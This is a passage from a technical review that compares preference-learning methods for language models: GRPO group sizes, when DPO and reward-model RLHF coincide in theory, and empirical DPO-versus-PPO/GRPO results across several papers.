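| Qwen 7B, MATH | 75.2 / 75.9 | 64.6 / 61.8 | 23.1 / 22.8 | 12.8 / 13.2 | 26.4 / 26.0 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 74.4 / 76.0 | 57.0 / 58.9 | 21.3 / 21.8 | 24.9 / 27.0 | 33.7 / 35.4 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
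| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 68.8 / 70.7 | 52.2 / 56.6 | 16.8 / 18.0 | 8.1 / 9.6 | 23.5 / 24.6 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 77.4 / 77.4 | 64.8 / 69.7 | 22.0 / 24.5 | 14.6 / 14.3 | 29.9 / 28.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

In the paper's results, groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. Training time fell by a smaller percentage than rollouts, as one would expect when hardware generates many responses in parallel.

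The 98.1% slightly overstates how well small groups did, because it includes the accuracy the models had before training. Averaged over the table, accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of sixteen, so the small groups kept about 94% of the improvement. Groups of sixteen scored higher in 19 of the 25 comparisons, but most of the gaps are under two points, and the paper reports no spread across seeds. The experiment also changed more than the group size. To keep 512 responses in every batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 prompts with groups of two and 32 with groups of sixteen, and they raised the learning rate eightfold for the small groups. Even so, for many developers, cutting training time to a fifth is worth losing about a point of accuracy.

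All the rewards in these experiments were verifiable, as were those in shorter tests on geometry problems with diagrams and on writing code. Wu and colleagues leave graded rewards to future work. The result may not extend to preferences, because the advantages in a group of two are always 1 and −1 unless the scores are equal. Scores of 2 and −1 therefore have the same effect as scores of 2 and 1.99. This does no harm with an answer checker, since different scores always mean that one answer is right and the other is wrong. But a reward model gives almost every pair different scores, and many of the differences are too small to trust. Larger groups at least let a wide gap count for more than a narrow one in the same group.

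### Prompts that are too hard

With right-or-wrong rewards, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail or all succeed. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. At a solve rate of 5%, this is 90% for groups of two and 44% for groups of sixteen.

Wu and colleagues answer that the total number of attempts matters more than how they are grouped. They are right when the number of responses is equal. At a 5% solve rate, one group of sixteen has a 56% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both a success and a failure, and eight separate pairs have a 55% chance of including at least one mixed pair. But their main experiment gave each question 20 responses over the ten passes when it used pairs and 160 when it used groups of sixteen. For a question with a constant solve rate of 1%, the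 chance of ever getting a mixed group is 18% with pairs and 80% with groups of sixteen. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the benchmarks for most of these models, the better group size depended on the model. After training on MATH, the DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of sixteen, but the 7B Qwen model did better with groups of two (38.9% against 34.2%).

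Using pairs also gives hard prompts less relative weight. If the contrast is equally strong across prompts, the average size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with very large groups and to p(1 − p) with pairs, where p is the solve rate. A prompt with a 5% solve rate therefore gets an average update 44% as large as one with a 50% solve rate when groups are very large, but only 19% as large with pairs.

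Silent groups are common in real data. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated that 59% of groups of four would be silent, 44% of groups of eight, and 32% of groups of sixteen. For 11.2% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed, so even a large group would rarely help. DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards silent groups and generates others. When Wu and colleagues added this to groups of two in a longer run on MATH, the result beat ordinary groups of sixteen in less time. Another remedy is to vary the group size. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that the model first solves on its tenth attempt, so a group of eight would be silent, while an easier prompt may need only two or three responses.

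Other evidence suggests that larger groups still have some value. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with groups of two, four and eight, using three seeds. In every case, the individual responses' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions. This fits the idea that GRPO is essentially one contrast, which extra responses mostly refine. Training was still faster with larger groups, but it required up to four times as many responses per prompt.

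### Is GRPO's contrast a good one?

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* accepts that GRPO is contrastive but argues that it contrasts responses imperfectly, partly because it measures how much each response's probability has changed since the policy generated it, instead of how likely the response is now. Suppose a correct one-token response has risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, a ratio of 1.2, and a wrong one has fallen from 10% to 9%, a ratio of 0.9. The correct response is ahead by GRPO's measure, although the policy is still 75 times more likely to give the wrong one. DPO has a similar weakness because it measures change from the reference model.

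The other complaint is that, when rewards are right-or-wrong, GRPO gives all correct responses in a group the same weight and all incorrect ones the same weight. It doesn't distinguish a wrong answer that the policy strongly favours from one it is very unlikely to repeat, while DPO's w does make this kind of distinction.

The paper's alternative, ConSPO, borrows from the DPO family on both points. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. It then compares each correct response with all the incorrect ones in its group, and updates the model more strongly when the correct one is not clearly ahead. It also requires a margin that grows during training. On seven mathematics benchmarks, ConSPO averaged 44.4% against 40.0% for GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 57.5% against 55.1% on a 7-billion-parameter one. Replacing the new comparison with GRPO's simple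 difference lowered the smaller model's average to 42.7%, while restoring only the clipped ratios lowered it to 43.4%. The weighting therefore seems to matter somewhat more than the choice of score, at least on verifiable tasks, the only kind tested.

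## When should the two routes reach the same model in theory?

DPO and RLHF, the route through a reward model, aim at the same best policy, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/beta) and rescales them. Both are certain to reach it under four assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward.
- The reward model can represent that reward, and the policy can represent the best policy.
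- The preference pairs cover the possible responses, with enough labels to show how often each response wins.
- Every stage of training finds the exact optimum.

In the earlier two-response example, the reference model gives each response a 50% probability and beta is 0.5. The better response, A, has a reward higher by 1, so it wins 73% of comparisons. With unlimited labels, the loss on either route is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the real one, so both routes recover the reward difference and reach the best policy, which gives A a probability of 88.1%. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

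*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a different equality, which needs neither good coverage nor many labels. If the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the policy does implicitly, and the policy can represent the optimum, both routes have the same solutions on any dataset. This is because they fit the same loss over the same set of functions, and the reinforcement-learning step only turns the fitted reward back into a policy. Bad data would therefore give both routes the same bad model.

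The Bradley-Terry model does not have to be true for the two routes to reach the same model. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and no reward function can reproduce this cycle. With equally many labels for each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both routes return the reference model.

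These proofs assume the reinforcement-learning step is solved exactly, so they do not distinguish PPO from GRPO. GRPO fits their assumptions less well because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty from prompt to prompt.

### Must the reference model already rank the pair correctly?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also depends on a hidden condition that the best policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly. In the example above, if the reference model gives A only 5%, the best policy raises A to 28%, so B remains more likely. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives.

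The example contradicts the theorem. If A wins 73% of the labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A a probability of 28%, which is also the RLHF solution. The proof instead uses a pair that A always wins, so the loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely. But such one-sided labels would also push DPO past the best policy when the reference model is split 50–50. The equivalence fails in the proof because the labels don't reflect the true win rate, and a reward model trained on them would have the same problem. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's change of variables is valid whether or not their condition holds.

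Their experiments do support a practical warning about poor reference models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a beta of 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The reward typically added only 0.20 to the log-odds of the chosen response, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. The 45.5% therefore consists mostly of pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected response the higher probability. In another test, after they fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from 20% of the data, DPO scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while their variant, which adds a margin to each pair, scored 27.6%. They did not test RLHF, so the result supports modifying DPO but is not evidence for using a reward model.

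### A response outside the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen without coverage. In its example, a prompt has three possible responses, and in the only preference pair A beats B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

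If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^beta). C's probability does not appear in the loss, so the loss falls to zero whenever b is zero and a is not, even if the policy gives 90% of its probability to C, which nobody has judged. PPO cannot produce that policy, because its best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for C, which is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

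This result depends on the zero, but a language model gives every possible response some probability. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. The DPO loss is unchanged, so the policy with 90% on C still minimises it. PPO can now produce that policy too, because the single pair does not determine C's reward. With beta at 0.1, PPO gives C 90% if the reward model scores C 0.61 above A, but only 2% if it scores A and C equally.

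The point therefore holds in a weaker form. PPO moves to C only if the reward model overrates it, and the error must be larger when the reference model gives C a lower probability. If that probability is one in a million, C would have to score 1.53 above A. The DPO loss has no such protection. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models also misjudge unseen responses. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 11% to 23%, while the KL penalty restrained PPO even though its reward model made similar errors.

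The counterexample also shows only which policies the loss allows, not which one training will produce. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's, and leave C's unchanged. C's probability would then shrink, and training would approach PPO's solution.

Real networks share parameters between responses, so C's score can move as well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this helps. Each response has two features: (1, 0) for A, (0.5, 0.5) for B and (0, 1) for C. The reference model weights both features equally, so all three responses start at 33%. If people prefer B to A, training shifts weight to the second feature, which C has most of. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (−1, 3) gives A 1.6%, B 11.7% and C 86.7%. Both responses in the data become less likely, and this extrapolation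 to C is useful if C is the best response but harmful if C is bad.

### How much coverage each route needs

Song and colleagues object that the counterexample of Xu and colleagues relies on labels that always favor the same response in a pair, which would require an infinite difference in reward, and on arbitrarily large errors in DPO's implicit reward. They show that DPO can fail without either condition. Suppose the reference model never produces C, beta is 0.1, and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are each 0.01 too low. Then A and B have 90.5% of the probability they should have, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. The KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite, so the policy's value under the shared objective is minus infinity.

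They then bound how far each route can fall short of the best policy:

DPO shortfall ≤ constant × C_global × √(error of the implicit reward),
RLHF shortfall ≤ constant × C_local × √(error of the reward model).

C_global is the largest factor by which any policy could raise the probability of any response above the reference model's. C_local is the same factor, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/beta, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. C_local is never larger than C_global, so RLHF's bound is never worse for the same reward error.

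This result favours a reward model, but it holds only if the reward model's scores are bounded. If the reward model could give C an infinite score, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

For language models, both constants can be enormous. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one-half under the reference model, C_global is at least 1.3 × 10^30. With R at 1 and beta at 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within that limit could still give this response a probability of 29%, which makes C_local almost 4 × 10^29. The KL limit itself is the more useful result, since RLHF satisfies it if solved exactly, while DPO may not.

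Song and colleagues tested this idea by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on new, unlabelled responses from the policy. On a summarisation task, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Some of RLHF's advantage over DPO may therefore come from controlling the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, which does not require a reward model.

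### When one of the models is too simple

Shi and colleagues keep unlimited data and exact optimisation, but drop the assumption that both models can represent what they need to.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too simple, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the best policy directly. If only the policy is too simple, RLHF has the right reward and finds the best policy available, while DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a worse policy. There are examples in which each route does strictly better than the other. When the policy is too simple, generating new pairs during training does not always close DPO's gap with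 RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two closer.

When both models are too simple but can represent the same rewards, the two routes again perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. Part of online DPO's advantage comes from extra information, because this version receives true preference labels for its new responses while RLHF keeps its original reward model.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model. The results matched the predictions but do not show which case applies to large models. Reward models are sometimes much smaller than policies, as in InstructGPT, which would favour DPO. But the policy has a harder function to learn, which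 favours RLHF.

Suppose a response has two words, and the reward is 1 if the second word is right and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets the second word right 90% of the time after opening word A and 10% of the time after opening word B. With beta at 0.5, the best policy's odds of choosing A over B are 4.1 times the reference model's. The reward does not depend on the opening word, but the policy still has to learn how the reference model tends to continue from each one.

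### How many labels each route needs

Unlimited data is the least realistic of the assumptions. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare how fast the two routes improve as labels accumulate. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and that the policy's log-probabilities, before rescaling, are a weighted sum of d_P features. With n preference pairs, the shortfall from learning with limited data is roughly

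RLHF: √(d_R / n),
DPO: d_P / (beta × n),

leaving out constants, log factors and terms for coverage. With equally many features, RLHF does better when labels are scarce, and DPO overtakes it when n exceeds d / beta². For 1,000 features and a beta of 0.1, the crossover comes at about 100,000 pairs.

But beta also affects how much reward the policy gives up by staying close to the reference model. Nika and colleagues measure performance by reward alone, so they count this lost reward as part of the shortfall. RLHF can remove it by setting beta to zero, but DPO cannot, because its shortfall would then grow without limit. The best choice for DPO is a beta of about √(d_P / n), which makes its shortfall √(d_P / n). DPO then loses its faster rate, and the comparison depends only on how many features each method must learn. If the reward needs 100 features and the policy needs 10,000, DPO needs about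 100 times as many labels to reach the same shortfall.

The comparison favours DPO when the features cannot represent the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data cannot remove, while DPO's extra error shrinks if beta falls as the data grows. Imperfect optimisation affects the comparison less, because in the same linear setting the error from stopping training early shrinks exponentially on both routes. However, Nika and colleagues analyse a modified policy-gradient method, not PPO.

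Shi and colleagues find that RLHF can have an advantage even when both models have the same number of features. In their example, responses have two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the policy cannot, because the probability of the first token also depends on how the reference model continues, which brings in the other features. With n preference pairs, the squared error in the learned reward is about k × log(d) / n for RLHF and at least about d / n for DPO. If 10 of 10,000 features are relevant, DPO's error is about 109 times as large, ignoring constants.

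This separation has been proved only under narrow conditions. Shi and colleagues prove a lower limit on DPO's error only when n is at least about d², or 100 million pairs in this example. RLHF's fast rate also requires an estimator restricted to k features, which generally requires searching a vast number of combinations. Shi and colleagues offer a more practical estimator, but its guaranteed error is about √(k × log(d) / n). At 100 million pairs that is roughly ten times DPO's error, so it does not establish an advantage for RLHF. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, however, ordinary reward models learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

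### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues offer a broader explanation for why RLHF might need fewer labels. Judging a summary may be simpler than writing one, and training may need fewer examples to learn a simpler function, even if the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. RLHF would then learn a simple reward and search only among the policies that are best for simple rewards, while DPO would have to search among all policies.

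If DPO could somehow be restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, it would provably reach the same answer as RLHF, provided the policy can represent that answer. The claims that human preferences have simple rewards, and that neural networks find them from fewer labels, remain hypotheses.

To test them, Swamy and colleagues trained two summarisation policies with the DPO loss, one on the original preference pairs and the other on its own new summaries, ranked by a reward model trained on those same pairs. The second policy did better. The reward model also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same checkpoint. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing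 them.

They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty. When summaries had only two words, another round of training with the reward model improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. When the score was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, which was not shown to the reward model, the extra round gave no improvement. Both results fit the hypothesis but have other explanations. Two-word summaries are much easier for a dataset to cover, so the theory of Song and colleagues also predicts a smaller gap. And a reward model that cannot learn the overlap score gives the policy little useful guidance, whatever causes the usual gap.

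The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage of a reward model should vanish with unlimited labels. In Swamy and colleagues' dataset, however, the advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the number of pairs. They suggest that identifying a good policy directly would take far more labels than the dataset contains.

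## With the same preference data, does DPO or PPO give the better model?

PPO usually gives the better model, although the earliest comparison favored DPO. PPO's lead is small when both methods start from a suitable model and learn from the same labels. The largest gaps in the literature come from experiments in which DPO also had a poor starting point or a different source of responses.

### DPO's early lead

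In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO and simpler baselines on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews, continued the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and later scored the results. Across 22 runs, they varied how far the policy could move from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. DPO had the highest average reward at every KL divergence.

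DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the true reward, the classifier's scores, directly. No policy can earn more true reward than the exact optimum at a given KL divergence, so PPO must have fallen some way short of that optimum. The proofs that DPO and reinforcement learning produce the same model assume that reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimum, which PPO did not do here.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's performance dropped much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO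 won 36% and PPO won 26%.

Whether DPO beat PPO depended on the judge and the prompt. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, based on 272 responses. Sampling error alone could move that figure by about six points in either direction. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when it asked only which one better covered the important points.

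In the third experiment, on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used the best of 128 sampled responses, picked by a reward model, as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat it. They used a stand-in because the only PPO model available had been trained by other developers, and they could find no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base model.

These results showed that DPO could match or beat the PPO implementations of the time. They were weaker evidence about PPO in general, because its results depend heavily on settings such as batch size, as Xu and colleagues found a year later.

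### Safe or helpful, but not both

Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Their most striking results come from SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They combined the two labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

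Two models from the dataset's developers, neither used in training, scored the results. In the table, higher scores are better for helpfulness and lower scores for harm. A helpfulness score of zero means a model is as helpful as Beaver, a model the same developers had released.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-tuned model | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
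| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
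| Repeated DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

When trained directly from the Alpaca model, DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4% and PPO reached 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from the starting point. Xu and colleagues suspected that the Alpaca model's responses were too unlike those in SafeRLHF, and when they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, DPO's safety rate rose to 71.8%. Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO procedure included a similar step for preference data from another model, so 55.4% understates what DPO achieves with that procedure.

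Filtering the data helped further. DPO reached 80.8% without the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and 95.8% without the pairs in which both were safe. But removing the pairs with two safe responses also eliminated DPO's gains in helpfulness, because under the labelling rule, helpfulness decided the winner only when both responses were safe.

Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in repeated rounds. The model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the latest DPO model became the reference for the next round. After two rounds, the DPO model's safety rate was slightly higher than PPO's, but its helpfulness stayed near −3, well below PPO's 1.69. The results were similar with the older Llama-1-7B, where repeated DPO was 100% safe with a helpfulness of −2.79, and PPO was 98.6% safe with a helpfulness of 0.66.

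No version of DPO was both safe and helpful. The most helpful one scored 2.46 for helpfulness, but about a fifth of its responses were unsafe. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, PPO scored 4.47, and 99.6% of its responses were safe. This is better evidence for PPO than the 44-point gap in safety, because PPO's advantage remains when both methods start from the same model.

The difference was smaller on ordinary dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset on which Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. When PPO was compared with repeated DPO, the gap narrowed to 36% versus 28%.

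### Was the code comparison fair?

PPO beat DPO by the widest margin on programming problems, which have verifiable rewards. On CodeContests, Code Llama 34B generated 1,000 programs for each problem, checked them against the public tests, and submitted ten to the hidden tests. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the model had five attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

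| | Fine-tuning only | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS competition level, 34B | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0 | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |

The 0% and 22.4% results come from training on different data. PPO trained the model on programs it wrote itself, using test results as feedback. DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, with no feedback on its own attempts. The two runs therefore differed in the loss, the source of the responses and the information available for training.

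A score of zero also suggests that the run collapsed. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems before DPO, but after one epoch of DPO it wrote many meaningless snippets. This is a serious failure, but we can't infer from it how well a stable DPO run would have done.

Repeated DPO is a fairer comparison with PPO because it trained partly on the model's own programs. For APPS, Xu and colleagues had the base model write five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. Repeated DPO still did worse than fine-tuning alone at all three model sizes tested (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters). However, for many problems none of the five programs was correct, and they then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, whereas PPO did not have to train on other people's code. With such a pair, the model can lower the DPO loss by learning to tell its own style from that of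 the dataset solution, without learning what makes a program correct.

PPO's advantage depended on model size. It more than doubled the share of competition-level APPS problems solved by a 34-billion-parameter model, but with a 7-billion-parameter model it did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. These results favour PPO when a developer has reliable tests and a model strong enough to pass some of them, but they provide little evidence about which method makes better use of preference pairs.

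### Five datasets with identical labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, studied that question much more directly. Starting from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. Four of the datasets had 60,908 pairs each, and the fifth, Chatbot Arena, had 20,465.

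They scored the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points. It omits factuality, where the gap was never more than 0.7.

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
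| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO came out ahead on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered several times more.

Some of the category averages depend on a single dataset. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have often preferred toxic responses. Training on those preferences cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on average. So PPO limited the damage from bad labels in one case, but did not generally make models safer. PPO's lead in reasoning also comes mostly from one dataset, Nectar. Coding is the only category in which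 PPO won on every dataset.

Ivison and colleagues also noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to work step by step through reasoning and mathematics problems, even when the prompt included no worked examples. This may explain part of PPO's gain in reasoning. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the two were almost level across the wider instruction-following category.

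Both methods used the same preference labels, but PPO also trained on its own responses, scored by a reward model. These responses needed no extra human labels, so the comparison is fair for a developer who has a fixed set of preferences and wants the best model. However, it cannot show whether PPO's lead comes from its loss, its reward model or the responses it generated during training.

PPO also lets a developer enlarge the reward model without enlarging the policy, which is impossible in DPO because the policy is its own reward model. When Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same UltraFeedback labels, its overall score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, compared with 61.0 for DPO. The benefit was mainly in mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

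### A wider gap on newer models

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model with and without writing out its reasoning first, mainly to test whether doing so improves answers to open-ended questions. All three methods used the same reward model and about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks covering chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge.

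| | Llama, no reasoning | Llama, reasoning | Qwen, no reasoning | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 28.3 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 |
| DPO | 34.5 | 36.3 | 33.7 | 37.4 |
| PPO | 36.5 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| GRPO | 40.5 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 40.2 |

GRPO scored highest, PPO second and DPO third in all four columns. On average, PPO led DPO by 2.4 points and GRPO led DPO by about 5. DPO's improvement over fine-tuning was roughly two-thirds of PPO's and half of GRPO's. PPO's lead over DPO was wider on the three chat benchmarks alone, at 3.5 to 7.5 points. On the Llama models, however, DPO did better than PPO on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as avoiding commas.

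Bhaskar and colleagues call their version of DPO "on-policy", but its pairs came from the model before DPO began. It was therefore offline DPO on the starting model's own responses, a more favourable set-up than the one that hurt DPO on SafeRLHF. All three methods used the same reward model, but for PPO and GRPO it scored new responses throughout training, so some of the gap may come from the extra scores.

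### Small models give no fixed order

Three studies from 2026 used smaller models, and two of them compared DPO with GRPO but reported no PPO results. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) built a statistics assistant from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using preference pairs written by Google's Gemini. They found DPO better and more consistent than GRPO. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single specialised model, but it suggests that GRPO is not always better.

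Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, using GSM8K's verifiable problems. On the GSM8K test set, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% with DPO and 32.5% with a GRPO variant. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with the GRPO variant, 54.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.1% with DPO. When Li tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter models on the harder MATH problems, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other.

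Part of the GSM8K gap may come from learning the expected answer format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted any format and 10.7% when it required the exact one. Li also reports that the rankings of fine-tuning and the DPO-style losses reverse with scale, but there was no GRPO run above 1.5 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, while fine-tuning added only 0.6 points.

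*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, June 2026) compared how six methods change the internal representations of models from three families. It also measured quality on MT-Bench, where GPT-5.4-mini gave each of 80 responses per model a score out of 10. Every method trained only a small set of added parameters, in one pass over a version of UltraFeedback.

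| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

PPO came first on SmolLM3, SimPO on Llama and DPO on Qwen. This is weak evidence that the best method depends on the model family, because no method except ORPO changed a model's score by more than 0.3 points. If the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 2 (an assumption), the average of 80 responses has a standard error of about 0.22, so most of these differences could be noise. The training was also so light that the methods had little opportunity to produce different results.

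ORPO's collapse on Llama is far too large to be noise, but its loss function may not be the cause. Sinha and colleagues gave ORPO a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned each loss separately, had found ORPO and DPO about equal.

Different settings may also help explain why SimPO was the best method on Llama in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues but the worst of the preference losses in Li's runs with 1.5 billion parameters. SimPO sets a target, gamma / beta, for how much higher the chosen response's average log-probability per token should be than the rejected one's. This target was 0.5 for Sinha and colleagues and 5 for Li, so Li's chosen responses had to be about 150 times as likely per token as the rejected ones to meet it.

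## How much of the gap comes from training on fresh responses?

When offline DPO performs worse than PPO or GRPO, the source of the training responses seems to matter more than the loss function. In the most direct test so far, DPO matched GRPO once it was trained on responses the policy had recently generated.

A response isn't fresh if another model generated it or if the policy has changed since generating it. PPO and GRPO avoid both problems. Public preference datasets usually have both, while pairs that a developer collects from the starting model have only the second. The repeated rounds of DPO that Xu and colleagues tried reduce the second problem but don't remove it.

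### The same loss, online and offline

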